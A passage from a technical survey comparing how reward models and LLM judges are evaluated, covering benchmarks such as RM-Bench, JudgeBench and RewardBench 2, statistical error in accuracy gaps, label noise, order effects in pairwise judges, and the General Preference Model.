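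RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Both responses come in three styles (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points), which makes nine pairs per prompt. "Easy" accuracy is measured on the three pairs where the chosen response has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy on the three where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy on the three where the rejected response is more elaborate. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best scorer in 2024, got 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, an average of 70.1%. Its hard accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so style clearly accounted for many of its correct choices.

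JudgeBench also uses answers from a single model, without planting any errors. Tan and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times on difficult questions with known answers, taken from existing tests. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. The pairs are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers.

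JudgeBench labels responses by whether they are correct, without anyone comparing them. Tan and colleagues avoided crowdsourced judgements because people often prefer a longer or more plausible answer to a correct one when the question is hard. A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong whatever response it is paired with, so if pairwise models are more accurate than independent scorers on these pairs, the reason can't be that annotators saw the responses side by side.

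Preference Proxy Evaluations, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages. A separate part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each and checks correctness against known solutions. On the harder prompts in the human part, the most accurate trained reward model in LMArena's results, Athene-RM-70B, matched the votes 66.6% of the time. The baseline NaiveVerbosityModel matched them 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model, at 59.3%. If that baseline simply picks the longer answer, as its name suggests, length alone predicts many of these votes.

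*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced pairs with groups of four responses, in most cases one correct and three wrong. The reward model must rate the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%, and a score of 75% is harder to reach than on a test of pairs. Most of the 1,865 prompts came from real users' conversations, and Malik and colleagues checked that none appeared in common tests of language models. In one domain, they added an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" and wrote programs to check which responses followed it. In another, two language models judged factual accuracy independently, and a response got a label only if they agreed. The Ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The final score is the unweighted average of six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495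 in the largest domain.

These benchmarks mostly assume that one response is better for everyone. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, the best response depends on what the user wants. For each of 1,097 original prompts, they generated four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a community workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice to check whether a reward model's ranking stayed the same.

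Because every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, a scorer that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the pairs right. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of them right. Zhou and Li's best result for picking the right response out of four was 49.3%.

### Recent scores

Independent scorers have improved quickly. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter scorer, with the paper's own system, in which a 27-billion-parameter language model looks up criteria and runs checks before it judges. The table shows these results beside those of the best independent scorer in each benchmark's own paper.

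| Benchmark | Guessing | Best scorer in the benchmark's paper | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skill-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (2024) | 50% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 50% | 64.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 25% | 76.7% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| RMGAP (2026) | 50% | 70.0% | 68.0% | – |

Some general-purpose language models score higher still when they act as judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two figures per benchmark for each of seven recent models, and all fourteen RewardBench 2 figures lie between 88.9% and 94.7%. Its JudgeBench figures for one of these models, Kimi-K3, are 93.5% and 80.5%, but they are probably not comparable with the JudgeBench column above. No whole number of wins out of all 350 pairs gives either percentage, while 144 and 124 wins out of the 154 knowledge pairs match them exactly.

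Leaderboards can also mix independent and joint judging. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked each generative model to pick the best of the four responses and, separately, to rate them one at a time, then reported whichever result was better. A leaderboard like this can show which system is strongest, but not how much the model gained from reading the responses together.

### How much of a gap is chance

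A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs someone could have collected, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points on 350 pairs and 0.7 points on 4,000. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 70% to 80% on a benchmark the size of JudgeBench. Skill-RM's 2.1-point lead over the Skywork scorer on JudgeBench is about seven pairs, too few to show that it is better. Results within categories are even less certain. In JudgeBench's coding category, one scorer got 54.8% and another 50.0%, a difference of two pairs out of 42.

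When two models judge the same pairs, a paired test is sharper. Many pairs are easy for both models or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose a pairwise model is right on 280 of 350 pairs (80.0%) and an independent scorer on 262 (74.9%), a gap of 5.1 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives the gap a standard error of 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. Now suppose that both models are right on 250 pairs and both wrong on 58. On the remaining 42, only the pairwise model is right on $b = 30$ and only the scorer on $c = 12$. The standard error of the gap is then

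$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 1.8 points. The gap is now 2.8 standard errors, and if the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen about 1% of the time. This calculation needs both models' verdicts on every pair, so nobody can do it from two published percentages.

### Wrong labels and disagreeing annotators

Some labels are wrong, or at least differ from what most people would choose. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels points the wrong way, at random. A model that agrees with the true preference on a share $a$ of pairs then wins in two situations: when it is right and the label is right, and when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. Its measured accuracy is

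$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

The first term, $e$, is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. If $e$ is 0.2, models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% have measured accuracies of 68% and 65%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 3. A perfect model would measure 80%. Because the standard error stays about the same, detecting the smaller gap takes nearly three times as many pairs.

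The error rate $e$ is not known directly, but agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate. If two annotators make independent errors at rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. This rearranges to $1 - 2e = \sqrt{2A - 1}$.

Published agreement rates vary widely. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 73% among their contractors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 63% for a widely used Anthropic dataset. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared pairs of arguments agreed only 56% of the time, barely more than chance.

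People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% for pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better".

| What people judged | Agreement | Implied error rate | A true 5-point gap becomes |
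|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT responses | 73% | 16% | 3.4 points |
| The same pairs three days later | 68% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | 63% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Pairs of arguments | 56% | 33% | 1.7 points |

The last two columns use the formula above, which assumes that every pair has a right answer and that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. Neither assumption is quite true, because two careful people may want different things, and annotators disagree more often on close pairs. The estimates also apply only to labels from a single annotator. If three annotators vote and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and a 5-point gap shrinks only to 4.

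Some studies correct for chance when they measure agreement between raters. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of responses to people with dementia and agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Language models agree with each other much more than people do. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement above 90% among models that labelled 300 pairs. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't mean the labels are right.

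Agreement between people and a benchmark's own labels can also be low. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is another large benchmark with labels from GPT-4. Three annotators judged a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with the GPT-4 labels on 75.4% of the pairs about helpfulness. On RewardBench, they agreed with the labels on 74.8% of comparable pairs and 72.4% of the harder chat pairs. Several reward models score above 95% on RewardBench's ordinary chat section. One explanation is that RewardBench's labels reflect how the pairs were built, which a model can learn to recognise but a person may not notice.

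This matters because the factor $1-2e$ holds only when label errors are random. Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer response even when it is worse. A model that also favors longer responses is then marked correct when it agrees with their mistakes, so its measured accuracy is too high compared with that of a model without this bias. Such label errors can widen the gap between the two models or even reverse it. Dropping close pairs removes many doubtful labels, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests only on "much better" pairs. But accuracy on these easier pairs doesn't measure a model's advantage on close ones.

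### What accuracy leaves out

Comparison accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, not by how much. Liu and colleagues ran one reward model on their Schrödinger's cat example. The correct response scored 4.48, and a version made wrong by changing one word scored 4.47. This counts as a full win, although the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability of just over 50%. A longer response with the same error scored 4.66, so comparing it with the correct response counts as a full loss. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the size of the differences matters there.

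The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 directly tests the size of score differences. It checks that every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and that the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A scorer that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "sock" −1.0 passes both checks. If it gives them 3.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the order is still right, but it fails the second check because green is only 0.1 above sock and 2.4 below red.

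Accuracy also can't show whether scores are comparable across prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which response scores higher. Any test that only compares responses to the same prompt has this limitation, including one with four responses per prompt.

Accuracy on pairs doesn't determine how well a model picks the best of several responses. Suppose a model scores the responses to ten prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones, which gives 30 comparisons between a good response and a bad one. If the model gets nine of these wrong, its accuracy is 70%. It still picks the good response for seven prompts if the errors all fall on three prompts, but for only one prompt if they fall on nine different prompts.

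Zhou and colleagues tested models on both pairs and selection in RMB, where a model passes the selection test only if it ranks the best response above all the others. On helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.5% on pairs and 36.5% on selection. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored slightly lower on pairs (65.3%) but much higher on selection (47.2%).

A reward model that is less accurate on single pairs of responses can still rank whole chat models about as well as a more accurate one. On the harder prompts in LMArena's human data, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was only 56.6% accurate, ten points below Athene-RM-70B. But when LMArena used each reward model's judgements to rank the chat models in the benchmark, the Skywork ranking was slightly closer to the human one (rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.93). Errors on single pairs can cancel out when thousands of comparisons go into a ranking,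 as long as they don't consistently favour particular chat models.

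## How a pairwise model judges two responses together

An independent scorer scores each response in a separate run and predicts a preference by subtracting one score from the other. Let $s(A, B)$ be the log-odds a model gives to response A being better than response B when A comes first in the input. For an independent scorer, $s(A, B)$ always equals $r_A - r_B$. For a pairwise model, it can be any number that the network computes from the prompt and the two responses. In the egg example, a pairwise model that gives A an 80% chance of being better has $s(A, B) = 1.39$, and it need not have scored A and B separately to get that number.

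### A classifier over both texts

PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin introduced in 2023, is an early and simple example of a pairwise model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. PairRM joins the prompt, the first response and the second response into one text, with special marker tokens between them. A language model processes this text, and a small output layer turns the hidden state at the last token into a prediction of which response people prefer. The design is nearly the same as an independent scorer's, except that the last hidden state reflects both responses.

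If the annotator chose the first response, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with $s$ in place of the difference between two scores. When training changes a response's score in a Bradley-Terry scorer, the change affects every comparison that includes that response. Training a pairwise classifier on one pair changes its output for other pairs only through the effect of the weight update on similar inputs.

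Other pairwise models keep the language model's original output layer and phrase the comparison as a question or instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Munos and colleagues that receives a text, two summaries and an instruction to output 1 or 2. The number the model assigns to one chosen token serves as $s$. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) ask whether one response is better than the other and train the model to answer "yes" or "no", using 261,760 comparisons labelled by people. Their input also has a slot for a special rule, which they leave empty for most prompts. They expect this format to carry over more of the language model's earlier training than a new output layer would, because the model has already learned to answer questions in words. Zhang and colleagues consider such designs ad hoc, since the wording and output layer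 vary between models and no principle determines which to use.

### A judge that writes before it names a winner

A generative pairwise judge writes an analysis of the two responses before giving its verdict. R1-Reward, a 2025 model for judging answers about images, works this way, according to Yang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline. As with a generative scorer, a second run can produce a different analysis and a different verdict. Xu and colleagues note that some developers reduce this variation by sampling several analyses and taking a vote. If the model chooses A in 70% of its runs, a majority of five runs chooses A about 84% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more stable, but it doesn't correct a judge that favors the worse response. If A is the worse response, the vote is wrong about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run.

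Four responses form six pairs. Yang and colleagues had each generative judge compare all six pairs and kept the response with the most wins. They also tried showing the judge all four responses at once and asking for the best. This made little difference for many models, but R1-Reward's accuracy on their image benchmark fell from 58.8% to 40.0%, so a judge built to compare two responses may be less accurate when choosing among four.

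### Scoring each response after the earlier ones

Yang and colleagues' joint model in *You Only Judge Once* combines parts of the scorer and the classifier. It reads all the responses in one text, with a separator token between them. A small two-layer network then turns the hidden state at the last token of each response into that response's score.

Because information flows only forward through the text, the hidden state at the end of the first response can't contain anything about the second. With two responses, the scores have the form

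$$r_1 = f(x, y_1), \qquad r_2 = f(x, y_1, y_2)$$

The first score is therefore an independent score, and only the second can benefit from reading the responses together. The preference can still reflect a comparison of the two responses, because it depends on $r_1 - r_2$, and $r_2$ can depend on anything in either response.

Suppose the model reads the egg responses with A first. It scores A at 1.2. When it reaches "a few minutes" in B, it has already processed "six minutes", and it scores B at −0.2. The difference is 1.4, which gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. With B first, the model scores B at 0.4 before processing A, then scores A at 1.3. The difference is 0.9, and A's chance is 71%. These numbers are invented, but the architecture allows the scores to change in this way whenever the responses swap places.

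### Where order effects come from

The same problem affects every model that reads two responses in sequence. Zhang and colleagues trace it to one-directional attention, the restriction just described, and to position encoding. With one-directional attention, the model can interpret B's words in the light of A's when A comes first. When B comes first, the model has to interpret B's words without A, and it can compare the two only while it processes A or at the end of the input. Position encoding makes the processing of a token depend on its place in the text, so the same sentence produces different hidden states at the start of the input and 400 tokens later.

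Xu and colleagues add pretraining as a cause. A model that starts from a pretrained language model often favors one position, such as the first, whatever the responses contain. A language model can also generally favor the word "yes" or the word "no".

An independent scorer has no order effect because it processes each response directly after the prompt, in a separate run. A pairwise model would have none if its log-odds only changed sign when the responses swapped places:

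$$s(A, B) = -s(B, A)$$

Mathematicians call this property *skew-symmetry*. In the egg example, $s(A, B)$ is 1.4 and $s(B, A)$ is −0.9, so the model prefers A in both orders but isn't skew-symmetric, because the two scores differ in size. Here the order changes the model's probability but not its verdict. Order affects accuracy only when the two orders give opposite verdicts.

### What an inconsistent pair does to accuracy

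Suppose a researcher tests a pairwise model on 100 labelled pairs, running each pair once with the chosen response first and once with it second. Each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Model's verdict on the pair | Number of pairs | Accuracy with chosen response first | Accuracy with chosen response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen response both times | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
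| The rejected response both times | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whichever response comes first | 14 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Whichever response comes second | 6 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100 | 76% | 68% | 72% |

On an inconsistent pair, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair, the expected score of a random guess. If $c$ is the share of pairs that the model gets right in both orders and $i$ is the share of inconsistent pairs, its average accuracy is $c + i/2$. Here that is 62% + 10%, or 72%. The model is right on 77.5% of the 80 consistent pairs, so the inconsistent pairs pull its average towards 50%. JudgeBench gives no credit for inconsistent pairs, so the same model would score 62% under its rule.

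The table also shows why a test should not use a single order. If every chosen response came first, this model would score 76%, and a model that always answered "the first one" would score 100%.

Comparing accuracy in the two orders doesn't show how many pairs are inconsistent. In the table, the two figures differ by 8 points, although 20% of the pairs are inconsistent. If the model favoured the first response on half of those pairs and the second on the other half, both figures would be 72% and wouldn't show the order effect.

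### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the order of the responses in the training data, as Yang and colleagues do, though they don't report how often their model's preference changes when two responses swap places. Zhang and colleagues say that shuffling helps but leaves the output highly asymmetric. That is plausible, because shuffling removes the average benefit of favouring one position, but most pairs still appear in only one order. The model can end up favouring the first response on some pairs and the second on others, which leaves the two accuracy figures equal.

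Xu and colleagues go further with their model, part of a training method they call Pairwise-RL. They put both orders of every pair in the same training batch, with labels that agree. They also add a penalty for disagreement between the two orders. Let $p_1$ be the model's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p_2$ its probability that A is better when A comes second. The training objective for the pair is

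$$L = L_{ce} + \zeta\,(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the right word and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Xu and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 0.1, deliberately small so as to keep some difference between the positions.

At that weight, the penalty is minor. Suppose the annotator chose A, and the model gives A 80% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for the first order and 1.20 for the second, so training reduces the inconsistency mostly by correcting the wrong answer in the second order. The penalty matters relatively more when the model prefers the right response in both orders but with different confidence, although the penalty and the ordinary loss are both small in that case. Xu and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained without the penalty, so its separate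 effect is unknown.

The third remedy applies when the model is in use. Xu and colleagues run it in both orders and average the two probabilities:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

Averaging the two runs removes the order effect completely, since swapping the responses only swaps the two terms in the average. If the responses are identical, both runs receive the same input, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 and the average is exactly 50%. Averaging also reduces random error in the estimates, but it requires a second run.

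When one order favours A and the other favours B, the average follows the more confident run. Probabilities of 80% and 40% for A average to 60%, so A wins, while 55% and 20% average to 37.5%, so B wins. This helps if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, and results from Xu and colleagues suggest that it does. On a set of Chinese-language pairs similar to the training data, their model's accuracy was 68.3% in one order and 68.4% in the other, and 69.5% after averaging. On a second set, with unfamiliar prompts, accuracy was 74.4% and 70.5% in the two orders, and 74.4% after averaging. On RewardBench, it was 89.5% and 90.2%, and 91.0% after averaging.

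The first set shows that equal accuracy in the two orders can hide an order effect. Averaging the probabilities can't change the verdict on a pair where both orders agree, so the gain of about 1.1 points must come from inconsistent pairs. At least 2% of pairs must therefore be inconsistent, and the real share is probably much higher. If averaging settles 60% of the inconsistent pairs correctly, the share is about 11%.

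### When the other response distracts the judge

Averaging removes the effect of position, but the model's judgment still depends on what the other response contains. That can help, as in the egg example, but it can also lead the model to base its judgment on a difference unrelated to quality.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open chat models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, prompted to act as judges. Each judge compared pairs of responses in both orders, with ties allowed, and also rated each response on its own from 1 to 7. The researchers first recorded which of two responses from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and ran the judge again. The pairwise verdict flipped to the rewritten response in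 about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for the separate ratings. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of change, and larger judges were not consistently less affected by the rewriting.

A low flip rate doesn't always mean a judge is good, since a judge that gave every response a 7 would never flip. Flips are measured against each judge's own earlier verdict, not against human labels, and no automatic check could confirm that the rewritten responses were no better than the originals, so some flips may have been reasonable.

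A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues answers part of this objection. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used a program to check that both responses followed all three. They then rewrote one of the responses in a distracting style. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. Separate ratings tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model, but pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, which means they nearly always chose a response for some reason other than its formatting.

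Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the effect of seeing both responses depends on whether the pairs are ordinary or misleading. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, with 1,131 human judgements. The misleading pairs came from LLMBar, a test with 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

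| Judge | Ordinary pairs, rated separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, rated separately | Misleading pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing the two responses made all four judges more accurate on ordinary pairs and less accurate on misleading ones. Part of the gain on ordinary pairs may come from ties. MT-Bench allows a tie as a label, and a judge that gives both responses the same rating declares one, even when people preferred one of the two. On the misleading pairs, the weakest judge lost the most accuracy and the strongest lost the least. GPT-4o's loss was six pairs out of 319, which could be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the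 more attractive response systematically misled it.

These judges were general chat models following a prompt, and a trained reward model might learn to ignore such features. But the one judge in the study trained specifically for evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, scored lower on the misleading pairs when it compared responses (39.2%) than when it rated them separately (48.9%).

Having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem either. All four GPT models did slightly worse on the misleading pairs this way, although some smaller Llama models did better. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaws in the worse response, even though the judge then chose that response.

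Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response in a separate run, without seeing the other, and then compare the two responses with both analyses in view. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36.1% to 54.2%. To check that the gain did not come simply from the extra analysis, they also had the judges write the same kind of individual analyses with both responses in view. GPT-4o mini then reached only 68.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 37.6%, so the benefit for these two judges came from hiding the other response during the analysis. GPT-4o scored 86.2% with either method, so hiding the other response made no difference to it. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR did about as well as plain comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 2 to 3 points worse for the other two judges.

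### Reading each response alone but comparing vectors

Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model, which processes each response separately, as an independent scorer does, but can represent patterns of preference that no independent scorer can. The language model takes the prompt and one response as input, and an output layer turns the final hidden state into a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then compares the vectors of two responses.

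In the simplest version, each vector has two numbers. If A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and B has $(b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds in favour of A are

$$s(A, B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping the responses gives $b_1 a_2 - b_2 a_1$, the same number with the opposite sign. The formula is therefore skew-symmetric, so the model can't have an order effect. Comparing a response with itself gives 0, which means a 50% chance of being preferred.

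The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is always 1 and the first is an ordinary score. A then has the vector $(r_A, 1)$ and B has $(r_B, 1)$, so the formula gives $r_A \times 1 - 1 \times r_B$, the difference between their scores. Letting the second number vary allows the model to represent more than score differences.

Take three responses whose vectors all have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart: A is $(1, 0)$, B is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The three comparisons are

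$$s(A, B) = (1)(0.87) - (0)(-0.5) = 0.87$$

$$s(B, C) = (-0.5)(-0.87) - (0.87)(-0.5) = 0.87$$

$$s(C, A) = (-0.5)(0) - (-0.87)(1) = 0.87$$

Log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of about 70%. The model therefore predicts a preference cycle, in which about 70% of judgements will favour A over B, 70% will favour B over C, and 70% will favour C over A.

No set of single scores can produce this cycle, because the three log-odds would be $r_A - r_B$, $r_B - r_C$ and $r_C - r_A$, which add up to zero, while the three numbers above add up to 2.6. If a scorer gets the first two comparisons right, its score for A is 1.73 above its score for C, so it gives C a 15% chance against A instead of the correct 70%. A scorer trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would do best by giving the responses the same score and predicting 50% every time. A pairwise classifier such as PairRM can represent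 the cycle because it computes each of the three numbers in a separate run, so they need not add up to zero.

For vectors of length 1, the formula equals the sine of the angle from A's vector to B's. If the vectors for all the responses to a prompt lie within the same half-circle, their angles put the responses in a consistent order. Cycles, which a scorer cannot produce, appear only when the vectors spread around more than half of the circle. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the sine almost equals the angle, and the model behaves like a Bradley-Terry scorer that uses the angle as its score.

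The full model uses longer vectors, divided into pairs of numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested vectors with two to eight numbers. Each pair contributes its own term to the log-odds:

$$s(A, B) = \sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,\left(a_{l,1}\, b_{l,2} - a_{l,2}\, b_{l,1}\right)$$

The weights $\lambda_l$ are never negative and depend only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of numbers could capture different qualities, such as helpfulness and creativity, and the prompt would determine how much each one counts. They scale every vector to length 1, which limits the log-odds. Without the weights, the log-odds could never exceed 1, so the model could never give a response more than a 73% chance of being preferred. The weights raise that limit, and so does a constant that rescales the log-odds during training. The training loss is again $-\log \sigma(s)$, computed after that rescaling.

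Zhang and colleagues also prove that vectors of this kind can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of log-odds for $n$ responses, if each response gets $2n$ numbers. The proof constructs the vectors from the completed table. A trained model has to compute a new response's vector from the prompt and that response alone, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

Unlike PairRM, a General Preference Model represents each response separately. The vector for "Boil it for a few minutes until it's done" is the same whether or not the other response gives an exact time, so the model can't use "six minutes" in one response to interpret "a few minutes" in the other. Adding a flattering sentence to one response also can't change how the model represents the other. If a General Preference Model is more accurate than a Bradley-Terry scorer built on the same language model, the reason can't be that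 it reads the responses side by side.

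## How large the accuracy gap is and what produces it

### Leaderboards and controlled comparisons

Two reward models on a leaderboard usually differ in much more than whether they read one response or two. In results that Song and colleagues collected from publications and public leaderboards, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, a pairwise judge, scores 90.3% on RM-Bench, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an independent scorer, scores 67.3%. Reading both responses is only one possible reason for that 23-point difference. The two models also started from different language models and learned from different data (22,000 examples for the judge and 80,000 for the scorer), and only the judge writes out its reasoning. On RewardBench, the judge scores 93.6% and the scorer 93.8%.

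Models of the same kind can differ just as much. Yang and colleagues tested two pairwise judges of images and videos, each with seven billion parameters. R1-Reward averaged 66.5% over six benchmarks and LLaVA-Critic averaged 49.2%, partly because LLaVA-Critic was trained only on images and got 14.7% on one of the video benchmarks. Skywork-VL-Reward, an independent scorer of the same size, averaged 63.0%. The pairwise judge is therefore 3.5 points more accurate than the independent scorer if it is R1-Reward, and 13.8 points less accurate if it is LLaVA-Critic.

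Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are a closer match, since both have 27 billion parameters and were trained on 237,000 examples. Song and colleagues class the generative model as pairwise and report that it beats the other, a Bradley-Terry scorer, on RewardBench (86.0% against 81.7%). It does worse on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations (64.7% against 68.3%), and with about 10,000 pairs that gap is far larger than chance would explain. The voters saw both answers side by side, so one might have expected the pairwise model to do better there.

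A controlled comparison builds both models on the same language model, trains them on the same data and tests them on the same pairs. The comparisons in the table come close, but each changed something besides the number of responses the model reads. All accuracies are percentages.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Also changed | Test | Independent | Pairwise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Bradley-Terry scorer | Qwen3-32B, 21,000 training pairs | Written reasoning, training method | Mean of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 71.6 | 77.7 | +6.1 |
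| Song and colleagues, generative scorer | Qwen3-32B, 21,000 training pairs | Rule for rewards in training | Mean of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 77.1 | 77.7 | +0.6 |
| Song and colleagues, smaller model | Qwen3-8B, samples per training pair | Rule for rewards in training | Mean of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 74.0 | 74.9 | +0.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, Molmo2-4B | Language model, 73,000 training samples | Loss for sets of more than two responses | Mean of six image and video benchmarks | 54.0 | 64.8 | +10.8 |
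| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | Language model, 73,000 training samples | Loss for sets of more than two responses | Mean of six image and video benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.1 | +2.1 |
| Jian and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | The trained model itself | Wording of the prompt | RewardBench | 84.3 | 87.0 | +2.7 |
| Jian and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | The trained model itself | Wording of the prompt | RewardBench | 87.2 | 89.7 | +2.5 |

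The gap depends heavily on which independent scorer the researchers chose. Song and colleagues trained a pairwise judge and three independent scorers from Qwen3-32B on the same pairs. The judge was 8.8 points more accurate than the regression scorer (68.9%), 6.1 points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry scorer and 0.6 points more accurate than the generative scorer. ReinDriveGen's 4-point gap comes from judging images of vehicles, a much narrower task than judging open-ended answers.

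### The largest gap comes from a weak scorer

The 10.8-point gap on Molmo2-4B is the largest in the table. The Molmo scorer averaged 54.0%, below the 59.7% that the same language model reached as a pairwise judge before any reward training. The scorer probably trained badly, which would widen the gap regardless of how much reading the responses together helps.

Yang and colleagues also average across two kinds of test. Four of the benchmarks consist of pairs of responses, and in the other two the model has to pick the best of four.

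| Test | Molmo2-4B, separate | Molmo2-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (pairs) | 57.7 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (pairs) | 61.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (pairs) | 64.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| VideoRewardBench (pairs) | 60.8 | 64.3 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| Average on pairs | 61.3 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
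| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 41.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 37.6 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |
| Average on best of four | 39.4 | 49.8 | 45.1 | 53.2 |

With Qwen3-VL-4B, the separate scorer is 0.9 points more accurate on pairs, so the accuracy gap as defined here is slightly negative. The joint model's overall lead comes from the two tests with four responses. Its training may explain this, because its loss covers all the responses in a sample at once, and 35.1% of samples in the full training data contain more than two ranked responses.

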